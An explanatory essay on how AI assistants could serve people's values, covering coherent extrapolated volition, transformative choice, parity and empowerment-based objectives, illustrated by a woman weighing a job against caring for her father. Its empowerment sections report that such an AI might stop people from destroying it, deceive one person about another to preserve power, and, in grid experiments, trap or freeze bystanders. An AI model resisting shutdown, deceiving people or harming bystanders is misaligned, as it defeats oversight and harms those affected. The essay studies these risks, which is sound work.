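None of these answers is conclusive. Someone who simply loves living with her parents would also say that her brother's help made no difference. The assistant would learn more from a real change than an imagined one, so it could help her persuade him to take the nights for a month and then ask her again. If she was bargaining, she will probably want to renegotiate, and if she had adjusted, the wish to leave may come back. The assistant can do this without a theory of the good life, but it must still decide that her brother's absence is a limit worth testing.

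### What she would want if she knew more

Another approach is to follow idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want under improved conditions. Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and others take this approach in their informed desire theories, also called full-information accounts. Bernard Williams gave an example that makes it seem reasonable, in which a man wants to drink a glass of what he thinks is gin but is actually petrol. Handing him the glass would follow his present want but would not help him.

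Information can add wants as well as remove them. The woman may have no desire to share a house with two old friends in the new city because she doesn't know that they have a spare room. The possibility of new wants makes idealisation more useful to her, but it also greatly increases the number of lives she might turn out to want.

A woman deciding whether to move away from her parents needs some things that her fully informed self would not want for herself. She may need a trial visit, for example, but her informed self would already know what the new city was like. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want, much as an experienced friend gives advice. Connie Rosati doubted that any adviser could do this for whole lives. To compare them fairly, the adviser would have to know what it is like to be both the daughter who stayed and the daughter who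 left, but someone who has taken on one outlook may no longer be able to appreciate the other.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal that an AI should follow the wants people would have after reflection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Most cases are harder to work out. For example, Fred may also want to kill a man called Steve and believe that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he disapproves of killing from hatred. If he would give up the plan once the hatred faded, his volition doesn't include it.

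Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also allow for how they would influence one another as they matured, because people don't develop values in isolation. It would then act only where these wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were, as well as how many people shared them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

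He describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means it could come out differently by chance, as when the woman would leave if she happened to meet an encouraging colleague and stay if she didn't. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when she would regret either choice. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now, ranging from a result she would readily agree with to one she would find incomprehensible.

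As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to promote anything but remain willing to prevent things. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. That would be a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor one for filling people's lives with more. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, an early version of the AI would leave the matter undecided and call a programmer.

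Yudkowsky is stricter with people who help their friends. He says they should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too inclined to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's rules for a genie are different, and it might grant a fatal wish after one ignored warning. The assistant that drafts a letter for the woman is more like a helpful friend than a genie, since she can read the letter and decide not to send it.

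### Which improved self?

Yudkowsky doesn't specify how to carry out the extrapolation. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that different ways of doing it can give different results, and that there is no neutral way to choose the right one. He is criticizing the view that something is valuable for a person because she would favour it after some process of improvement. On this view, the improved self's attitudes make the thing good for her, rather than revealing that it already was. We can check someone's judgment of the time against a clock, but we have nothing to check a procedure against if it is supposed to define the right answer.

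He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealisation includes reading it, she will become an egoist and regard the book as a revelation; otherwise she will regard it as brainwashing. Full information seems to require that she read it, but she may reasonably refuse.

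More facts don't remove the difficulty. The woman could know everything about both cities and still have to weigh her work against her father. The order in which she learned things might also affect what she wants, because people pick up values from whoever they meet and whatever they read. A version of her with full information would need a mind so large that she might find its wishes alien. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain why. Given a choice between creating those patterns and creating a world of happy puppies, Carlsmith is inclined to choose the puppies.

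The assistant could let the woman choose how to reflect, but she may be as torn about that as she is about where to live. She might trust long conversations with her family one day and solitary walks the next. Relying on her present view of reflection would also treat it as the one view she couldn't be wrong about. The assistant could instead rely on the view she would hold after reflecting well, but it would first need to know what counts as reflecting well. Her approval afterwards wouldn't settle that, because people can also come to approve of having been brainwashed.

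The most hopeful reply is that the procedures might converge, so that the woman would end up with much the same wants however she reflected, as long as she did it sensibly. Nobody knows whether this is true. Waiting for convergence is also risky for people who already have firm convictions, since they might give up something they care about for the accidental result of a procedure they barely understand.

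A more modest reply is to follow only the wants that many procedures agree on. Suppose the assistant could run three. One gives the woman all the facts, another also removes her fear of what her aunts will say, and the third has her talk it over with her family for a year. She leaves after either of the first two and stays after the third. But after any of the three, she wants a paid carer for the bad nights and wants her brother to do his share. The assistant can help with both without deciding where she should live. Carlsmith allows for something like this. His plausible improved selves may differ in many ways, but hardly any want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him.

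This seems to be the best use of idealised preferences, and it fits Yudkowsky's advice to take a "no" more seriously than a "yes". It isn't neutral, though, because somebody has to choose which procedures to consult, and her aunts could propose a fourth that removes the agreement about her brother.

An assistant can also improve her situation one small step at a time, without relying on what a much more reflective version of her would want. It could suggest that she sleep on the decision, check the cost of care and speak to someone who has made a similar move, asking her before each step whether she wants to take it. Small steps can still add up to a large change, and the choice of whom she speaks to makes some answers more likely than others, but she can see where the steps are leading and stop.

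Carlsmith concludes that people cannot escape making their own choices by deferring to the selves they would become. He treats improved versions of himself as advisers. He can imagine their advice and give it considerable weight, but he must decide which of them to listen to, and that choice partly creates the person he will be. Philosophers still debate whether value or reasons depend on an idealised self at all. Reitsma's *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (2026) criticises one recent account of this kind and defends a simpler form of subjectivism.

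Carlsmith's argument is a weak objection in the petrol case, where the information helps the drinker achieve his goal. It is a much stronger objection to an assistant that tells the woman she would really want to leave if she thought about it properly, because the assistant's idea of thinking "properly" may already assume that conclusion.

### Choices that change the person who makes them

Sometimes a person may have no existing preference for reflection to uncover, as L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience can teach a person something she could learn in no other way, as the first taste of an unfamiliar fruit does. It can also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main examples are having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire.

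Such choices are hard to make in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for oneself and how likely it is. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't estimate how good life as one would be. Her vampire friends all recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes. If the thought of drinking blood revolts her now but she would love it afterwards, she also has to decide which attitude counts.

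The woman's move could be transformative if she has never lived away from her parents. She can find out the rent and the hours, but she can't easily find out what it will be like to hear about a bad night over the phone, or whether after a year she will still think a good daughter ought to have been there.

Paul's critics think that people can still choose rationally. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone can learn from testimony that an experience would be good for her, even if she can't imagine it. Richard Pettigrew suggests treating one's own future values as another uncertainty in the decision. Suppose that, judging from people in similar situations, the woman has a 60% chance of coming to value the new life at 9 and a 40% chance of valuing it at 2. Moving then has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. If staying is worth 6, she should slightly prefer to move.

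Paul replies that a person who decides by such figures gives up something important, because she treats her own life as a case in a survey. That objection is fair against someone who relies only on the survey, but it doesn't show that she should ignore it. Changed values are a harder problem, because comparing 9 on her later scale with 6 on her present one requires a common scale and a weight for each self. Pettigrew proposes averaging the values of past, present and future selves, with weights that the person sets. The weights can then decide the result, as they can in Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences.

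Barnes instead replies that a woman who has never wanted children can rationally decide against having them because of what she values now, without imagining motherhood or predicting whether she would come to love it. Similarly, if the woman with the job offer were certain that she wanted to be with her father in his last years, the possibility of becoming someone who didn't mind being away would give her little reason to go.

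Paul suggests that people can choose partly for the sake of discovery. The woman would then ask whether she wants to find out who she would become in the new city. An assistant can help by arranging a short trial, so that she has some experience of the city before she commits. But she would be wrong to treat the trial as a neutral test, since three months there may have changed the standard she judges it by.

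### When neither option is better

A person could also know all she needs to know, keep the same values, and still find neither option better. Suppose the woman has spent a month in the new city, found a good carer and talked to everyone concerned, and she judges that neither taking the post nor staying is better. Her judgment doesn't necessarily mean that the two are equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses a small improvement to test whether two options are equally good. Suppose the employer adds £500 a year to the salary, which makes the post better than it was. If the original post was exactly as good as staying, the improved one must be better than staying. But the person choosing still doesn't find it better, so the original post and staying were not equally good, even though neither was better than the other.

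In *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), a workshop draft, Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that they have very different merits, each is better in some respects, and overall they belong in the same neighbourhood of value. Most theories allow only three relations between two options (better, worse or equal), and Chang adds parity as a fourth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' preferential gap is a similar idea, but it concerns a person's preferences, while Chang's claim is about the options themselves.

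Another possible explanation is that the two lives can't be compared at all. Chang argued against this in earlier work, and the argument also applies to the woman's choice. A dreadful job in the new city would clearly be worse than staying, so the two can be compared. If we improve the dreadful job in small steps until it becomes the actual offer, it seems odd that one slight improvement should suddenly make comparison impossible.

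The choice may also be hard because one option is better and the woman doesn't know which. Chang replies that even an all-knowing god could find it hard to choose between life as a tax accountant and life as a lumberjack. She also argues that someone tasting two teas may know everything about which tastes better to her at that moment and still find that neither does, and that making one slightly tastier doesn't make it better than the other. Chang admits that such cases are trivial. They show that ignorance isn't the only source of hard choices, but it will usually be one source when the decision is about jobs and parents. The assistant should check what the woman could still find out before it concludes that her options are on a par.

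John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague in cases like these, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. The argument from small steps does look like the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Chang answers that we can settle a vague case by stipulation or a coin toss, as when we decide whether to call an odd-looking vehicle a bus, but that no judge should choose a child's foster home that way. This reply isn't decisive, since a coin toss might be offensive simply because so much is at stake for the child, whatever the correct theory of "better" is.

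### Committing to an option

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one or drift into it. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which under the right conditions gives the option new value for that person. If the woman commits to being there for her father, staying may become the better choice for her. Her commitment also changes her later reasons, so a recruiter's offer the following spring should matter less than it once did. If she drifts into staying, she stays for good reasons but doesn't stand behind the choice, and the offer matters as much as before.

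Chang holds that a person can create a reason by an act of will only in hard choices, where the existing reasons don't settle what to do. Without this limit, a person could justify any option, even a clearly worse one, by committing to it. A sceptic might still say that the woman has only formed a firm intention, and that this is enough to explain her lack of interest in the recruiter.

Chang thinks AI systems go wrong when they pursue a value through a stand-in that contains no value judgement. Amazon wanted its recruitment tool to find the best candidates, but had it look for people like those the company had already hired, most of whom were men. The tool then marked down applications that mentioned a women's chess club. Chang would have systems work from value judgements such as "she is a creative colleague". She doesn't think idealised preferences are a good substitute for these judgements.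 A narcissist with perfect logic and full information may still be a narcissist, and if we also require him to respond to human values, those values are what make his preferences a good guide.

Her other conclusion is that a system needs "hard choice" among its possible answers, besides recommending either option or calling them equal. One design she mentions gives each standard a range of weights. Suppose the post scores 8 for work and 3 for family, while staying scores 3 and 8. If w is the weight on work and the rest goes to family, then

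post = 8w + 3(1 − w)  staying = 3w + 8(1 − w)

The post wins when w is above 0.5, and staying wins when it is below. If the assistant can say only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it reports a hard choice. A rise that lifts the post's score for work to 8.2 doesn't settle the choice, because staying still wins at 0.4 (6 to 5.08) and the post still wins at 0.6 (6.12 to 5). If the woman commits to being there for her father, the assistant might narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.45. Staying then wins across that whole range, even with the rise, and the assistant uses the new range for her later decisions.

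The calculations would look the same if the range represented the assistant's ignorance of her values. Chang accepts that philosophers could interpret the mathematics in several ways. The interpretation still matters in practice, because an assistant that doesn't know the person's values should ask more questions, while an assistant facing parity should let the person decide.

Chang insists that the commitment must actually take place. In her example, a hiring tool finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. The hiring committee commits to productivity, and the tool gives productivity slightly more weight. If the committee only pretends to commit, the tool will rank later candidates by a standard the committee doesn't hold, and will fail to return some hard choices to the committee. The tool also shouldn't act on a perfect prediction of what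 the committee would have committed to, since on Chang's view a commitment that nobody has made creates no value. For the same reason, an assistant that correctly predicted that the woman would commit to her father should still not decline the post on her behalf.

The draft reports no results. The philosopher Kit Fine is working on the mathematics and engineers are building versions of the system, and Chang says the difficulties are numerous. She accepts that asking humans for decisions frequently will make such systems too slow for some uses, but thinks those uses may not suit AI anyway. The delay hardly matters for one woman with two weeks to decide. The bigger difficulty is that, on Chang's account, reasons cannot guide a commitment, so the assistant can't tell from the woman's reasons whether she has committed freely or because she has long been used to a brother who never helps. It would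 have to ask about him earlier, while she is still deciding whether the choice is hard.

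## Can an AI help people without knowing their goals?

The assistants discussed so far try to find out what the woman wants, and they may get it wrong or change it by asking. An assistant could instead try to increase how much she can bring about. For example, if it persuades the employer to wait another month, she can still accept the post, refuse it or come to an arrangement with her brother, and the assistant doesn't need to know which she would prefer. Several research groups have used a measure of how much a person can bring about, called empowerment, as a goal for AI systems that don't know what people want.

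### Influence measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. They treated a person's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them, meaning the most information that the actions could carry:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a series of actions, S′ is the state of the world a fixed number of steps later, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person could pick her actions. If the woman could send the employer any of four replies, and each led to a different arrangement, she would have log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the employer had already decided and every reply had the same result, she would have none. If she had two replies and an online form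 swapped them one time in ten, she would have about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

This is hard to calculate for anything much larger, so later researchers used substitutes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two. Du and others (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when a person acts at random. Myers and others (2024) used contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. They also measured the information in the actions a person tends to take, rather than the maximum, and called this effective empowerment.

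With that last change, the woman's effective empowerment is zero if she is free to leave but certain to stay, because her actions carry no information. An assistant that tried to raise it could succeed by making her less predictable, without giving her any new options.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often begin well, then write a long block based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The programmer accepts the block and then has to repair it. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop at the next real decision.

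Their training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution attempted by a language model. The method cuts a solution at a random point and looks at what comes next. A model that sees only the code so far, and not the problem, estimates how likely that continuation is. The method then finds

i* = the largest i for which −log P(next i tokens | code so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write those i* tokens (words or pieces of words) and no more. The threshold η was 0.32 in the main simulations, which by their formula means that the whole continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. Nobody has to rate suggestions, and the assistant never has to infer the programmer's goal.

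The connection with empowerment is fairly loose. The information a token carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself, so predictable tokens carry little. An assistant that writes them leaves the programmer free to write tokens that may matter more. But unpredictable tokens don't always matter. A joke in a comment is hard to predict but doesn't affect what the program does.

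An assistant that applied the same test to the woman's letter would fill in the address and the thanks, but would probably stop after "I have decided to", where a biased writing assistant would supply an ending. If it gave a refusal a 73% probability, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 80% would make it stop there. But in their study with real programmers, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6%. At that setting, the assistant could write the refusal for her.

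In most tests, another language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own, or declared the program finished. The researchers used 554 competition problems, three models as assistants and two as programmers. They report that their method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline.

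The detailed results in the same paper don't support an average that high. Compared with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens, the method raised success by between 31% and 191% across the six pairings, averaging about 107%. The baseline was also weak. In the pairing with the smallest gain, the programmer solved 16.7% of problems with the baseline, 19.8% with an untrained model limited to ten tokens, and 21.8% with the new method. The difference between 19.8% and 21.8% could easily be due to chance. Still, the new method did better in all six pairings.

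Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the new one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and these were roughly half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. In the simulations, an assistant trained to stop after a random number of tokens did worse than the new method, which suggests that where the assistant stops matters, but no human programmer tried that version.

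### Counting the goals a person can reach

Having an influence on the world doesn't guarantee that a person can get what she wants. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed a measure based on goals, which also allows for people's mistakes. They define a goal as any set of states of the world that someone might want, and require every state to belong to at least one goal. For each goal g, the AI estimates C(g), the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, reduced for delay. It bases this on a model of how people with that goal behave, including their errors and the social norms they follow. It forms no view about which goals she actually has. Her power is

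I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Ignoring delay, if she is certain to attain whichever of four goals she tries for, she has log₂ (4 × 1²) = 2 bits. If her chance of attaining each goal she tries for is only one half, she has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Without the square, she would have log₂ (4 × ½) = 1 bit, the same as with two goals she was certain to attain.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. If every goal counts equally, and a goal with the same chance of success in two situations doesn't affect how they compare, power must depend on a sum with one term for each goal. Delaying everything equally should not change which situation gives more power, so each term must be C raised to an exponent. They also want two certain outcomes to count for more than two coin tosses, so the exponent must be above 1. A person's power over two unrelated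 matters should add up, which requires the logarithm.

None of these conditions requires the exponent to be exactly 2. The main argument given for 2 is symmetry. If four outcomes each happen a quarter of the time whatever the woman does, the formula gives log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits, which is as far below zero as complete control over four outcomes is above it. But with an exponent of 2, she also scores 0 both when she has an even chance of getting whichever of four lives she aims for and when she is certain to lead one particular life whatever she does. This is odd, because many people would prefer the even chance.

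Since the measure allows for mistakes, an AI that maximised it would not keep adding options. Suppose the woman chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, with β = 2, a utility of 1 for the option she wants and 0 for the rest. The best number of options is then e² − 1, or about six. Six options give her 1.09 bits, but twenty give her only 0.65 because she often picks the wrong one. Channel capacity does not account for such mistakes, so it would be higher with twenty options.

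The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time and care slightly about delay, the AI asks once before it acts. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to requests, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Some of the other predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also deceive people about one another if the truth would leave them with less power. For example, it could falsely tell the woman's brother that she had already accepted the post, so that he would start taking some of the nights. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for this kind of deception and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. So far they have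 worked out the behaviour only on paper, in small mathematical examples.

### Power in a population

An AI that affects several people needs some way of combining their power. Heitzig and Potham propose

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum covers everyone affected, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ controls how strongly the formula favours equality. The term 2^(−ξ·I) is large for someone with little power and almost zero for someone with a lot, so extra bits for the powerful hardly change the total. With ξ = 1, two people who have four bits between them score as follows.

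| Division of four bits | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | ¼ + ¼ | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | ⅛ + ½ | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 1/16 + 1 | −0.09 |

The value of ξ also determines how much one person may lose for the sake of others. Suppose the woman and her parents have 1 bit each, and the assistant could increase her parents' power by taking away her last bit, leaving her able to do nothing except look after them. With ξ = 1, the sum is 1.5 before the change. Afterwards the woman alone contributes 1, so the change lowers the sum, and counts as an improvement, if each parent ends up with more than 2 bits. With ξ = 2, the sum starts at 0.75. The woman would still contribute 1 after the change, which is already more than 0.75, so no gain for her parents could justify it. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham gave ξ = 1 as an example. The 2026 paper doesn't specify a value, so a designer has to decide whether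 to allow such a trade.

### Harm to bystanders

A personal assistant normally serves one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, November 2025) examines what happens to bystanders when an assistant empowers only its user. Bystanders are people the assistant's actions affect but whom it isn't there to help. In the paper, a bystander is disempowered if their effective empowerment, added up over time, is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

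The experiments used a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal that moved once they reached it. Boxes and walls could block their way, and the assistant could move boxes. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and another to help the user reach a goal it inferred. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and recorded how often the bystander lost power.

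| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would have done nothing for the user. When it could freeze the bystander, it sometimes did so whenever the user was near. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

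These percentages are not estimates of how often personal assistants will harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts first surrounded the user with boxes, then kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the assistant had many boxes to move and the bystander often had a clear route that could be blocked. Even a small fall in empowerment counted as harm. The differences between the two assistants are more informative because both faced the same layouts. They show that the harm depends on what the designers ask the assistant to maximise, especially when it has a lot of control.

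As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

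A plain sum of people's power can still rise when one person loses a lot. If the user's power goes from 1 bit to 3 and the bystander's from 1 to 0, the sum rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham's population formula, with ξ = 1, falls from 0 to −0.17, so an AI that followed it would avoid the change. The formula also corrects the basic fault in the grid experiments, where the objective left out the bystander's power.

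The formula would not prevent every loss that Yang and colleagues call disempowerment, though, because it measures how much power people end up with, not who loses some. Suppose the woman has 1 bit and her brother has 5, largely because she does all the nights. If he takes a share of the nights, and he drops to 3 while she rises to 2, the formula's value rises from 0.91 to 1.42 despite his loss. I would count that in the formula's favour, but it means the same change can be harmful by one paper's standard and not by the other's.

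The population formula is also difficult to apply, because the assistant needs a model of what each affected person could do and how they tend to behave. Yang and colleagues note a similar difficulty with their own remedy, which requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. An assistant that followed the formula would also no longer work mainly for the woman. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI helps its user as long as it doesn't expect the total power of everyone affected to fall over time. Nobody has yet tested the formula or this compromise on the grid layouts.

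### Counting options without judging them

When every goal is either certain or impossible, Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power is the logarithm of the number of certain goals. It makes no difference what the goals are. Economists have argued about this kind of counting since at least 1990, when Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published a proof about ranking sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They began with three conditions:

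- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove a shared option from both, their order stays the same.

Together these conditions allow only one ranking, which is by the number of options. Take the sets {a, b} and {c, d}. By the first condition, {a} and {c} rank equally, so adding b to both shows that {a, b} and {b, c} rank equally. Likewise, {b} and {d} rank equally, so adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} rank equally. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally. Replacing the members of larger sets one at a time in the same way shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. By the second condition, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Since {a, c} ranks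 equally with every other pair, any three options rank above any two, and the same steps work for larger numbers.

Sen objected that a choice among three bad options doesn't give a person as much freedom as a choice among three good ones. He thought a person's freedom depends partly on what she values, so he rejected the first condition. If the woman's only option is the life she would have chosen anyway, she seems freer than if her only option is a life she hates.

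Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend counting either, and they had doubts about the third condition. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only by blue car. Their freedom is equal, and under the third condition it should remain equal if we also offer each of them a red car. But a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours.

Diversity is one possible answer to the example of the cars. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a theory in which the value of a set depends on the features that at least one of its options has. A second car then adds only its colour. But somebody still has to decide which features matter and how much. On a list of addresses, a flat next door to the woman's parents may look almost the same as living with them, but it would be very different for her at three in the morning.

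Other economists, including Pattanaik and Xu in later work, have counted only the options that a reasonable person might choose. If reasonable people would all choose the same thing from a set, the other options in it add nothing. This doesn't fully answer Sen, because a set of three good options and a set of three bad ones could each have one obvious favourite, and both would then score 1. We could instead combine all six options and count those that a reasonable person might choose from the whole list. The bad ones would then score nothing. But we would have to decide which preferences are reasonable. The woman's aunts might think it unreasonable to leave an ill father for more interesting work, and her colleague might think it unreasonable to turn the work down.

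The philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without judging the value of particular options, partly because people don't know what they will come to want. His argument gives an AI that doesn't know a person's goals a good reason to keep her options open. It is a weaker reason for giving each option the same weight, since the AI can be fairly sure that she doesn't want to drink petrol without knowing what she does want.

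### Who writes the list of goals?

Sen's objection applies to the AI measures. If the woman can reliably reach any of three different lives, she scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, whether those lives are all miserable or all good. Yang and colleagues' measure likewise distinguishes between the squares the bystander might reach only by how reliably the bystander's actions lead there. This does no harm on a grid where goals appear on random squares, but people's goals aren't distributed that way.

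The way the designers describe the goals can also decide the result. Suppose the assistant's list has seven entries for life in the new city, one for each district, and one for life at home. If she could live in any district she chose, taking the post would give her log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and staying would give her 0. If the list instead had one entry for the city and seven for home, such as a rota with her brother, a paid carer at weekends, or a flat next door, staying would give her 2.8 bits and taking the post would give her 0. The list can therefore favour one life over the other even though the designers have said nothing about which is better.

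Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, since some goals may have many more variations than others, and that someone could exploit this. They offer the alternative of treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the need for a separate list of goals, but the result depends on how finely the AI's model of the world divides things into states. A model that has learned mainly from property listings and job advertisements would probably distinguish many ways of living in the city but few ways of sharing the care of a parent.

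They also expect designers to get the goals from language models, which have learned from statistical data about what people want. This would exclude most of Sen's bad options, much as the economists' reasonable preferences do. It would also tend to leave out unusual goals, so if a young man wanted to become a monk, the assistant might give little weight to keeping that possibility open.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the AI learns about her. They describe this as a middle ground between pure empowerment and the assistance games discussed earlier. It seems the most sensible version to me, but an AI that learned the weights from the woman would again have to interpret her answers and avoid influencing them.

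### Options that matter to the person

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities to set out a model of assistance in which adding options is not enough. A person's opportunities depend on her resources, her abilities, the society she lives in and how she uses what she has. A car, for example, gives her a way to visit her parents only if she can drive and there are usable roads. London and Heidari use Q for the set of all the ways of living open to her, but they measure her freedom by two smaller sets rather than by the size of Q.

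London and Heidari describe two sets of lives for the person being helped. The first, Q*, contains the ways of living that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability. They use Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, which includes bodily health, affiliation and play. The second, M, contains the lives that are best by her own considered values. A life belongs to M if no available alternative is at least as good by all of her values and better by at least one. They don't combine these values into a single score, so M can contain several very different lives.

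For example, in the discussion of hard choices, the post scored 8 for work and 3 for family, while staying scored 3 for work and 8 for family. Neither option scores higher on both, so both belong to M. Suppose the assistant finds a third option.

| New option | Work | Family | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull job in a third city | 2 | 2 | Q grows, but M stays the same |
| The post, with two days a week at home | 8 | 6 | M improves, because this is better than the original post |

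London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds to what a person can do. Their example is a smart speaker that plays music without a phone. Some people enjoy this, but it does little for most people's plans. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or advances the life she values. By this standard the dull job is at best a weak benefit, although it would increase her power if power were measured by counting attainable goals. The distinction meets Sen's objection, but only because the model includes her values and a list of capabilities that everyone is supposed to need.

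The model also limits what an AI may do to people. If a person has an acceptable way of living, the AI must not leave her without one, so Q* must not become empty. For each life in M, it must also leave her an option at least as good by all of her values. If the assistant let the job offer lapse because it expected her to stay, it would break this second rule, even if she would have stayed.

London and Heidari allow some paternalism, but only under strict conditions. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a train going the wrong way, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man has missed a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does little harm. An assistant that exchanges messages with the woman over two weeks nearly always has time to tell her what she has missed,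 so it could hardly ever justify overriding her choice on these grounds.

These rules cover everyone whom an AI system affects, including people who never use it. The assistant may not arrange the woman's departure in a way that leaves her father without any acceptable life, however much she gains. This protects a bystander more firmly than Heitzig and Potham's formula, which can trade one person's losses against other people's gains if ξ is low. But the rule about M may be too strict. If in her brother's favourite life he never takes a night, a rota would deprive him of that life. If she gets the post, another applicant loses it. Read literally, the rule would forbid the assistant to help with the rota or the post, just as Carroll and colleagues' most cautious standard would forbid most kinds of help.

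The model also requires much more knowledge than the empowerment measures. Heitzig and Potham object that an AI would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. London and Heidari assume that a person's values are fixed, well informed and considered, so an assistant would first have to find out what those values are. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and don't intend it to be turned into software that checks compliance automatically. Ethicists and engineers would still have to ask the woman whether two days a week at home would improve her life.

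## How can one ideal of freedom take different forms in different ways of life?

A friend in the new city tells the woman that taking the post would set her free. Her mother says she is free already, because nobody at home has ever stopped her from doing anything. The friend and the mother both know roughly what she could do, but they disagree about what is in her way and what she would want freedom for, so counting her options won't settle the question.

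### Three accounts of freedom

Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty in a 1958 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes negative liberty as the absence of something, such as obstacles or interference from other people, and positive liberty as the presence of something, such as self-mastery. The woman's negative liberty depends on how much she can do without interference, and her positive liberty depends on who or what controls what she does. Her mother is talking about negative liberty. The friend might agree that nobody interferes and still say that guilt has controlled the woman's decisions for years.

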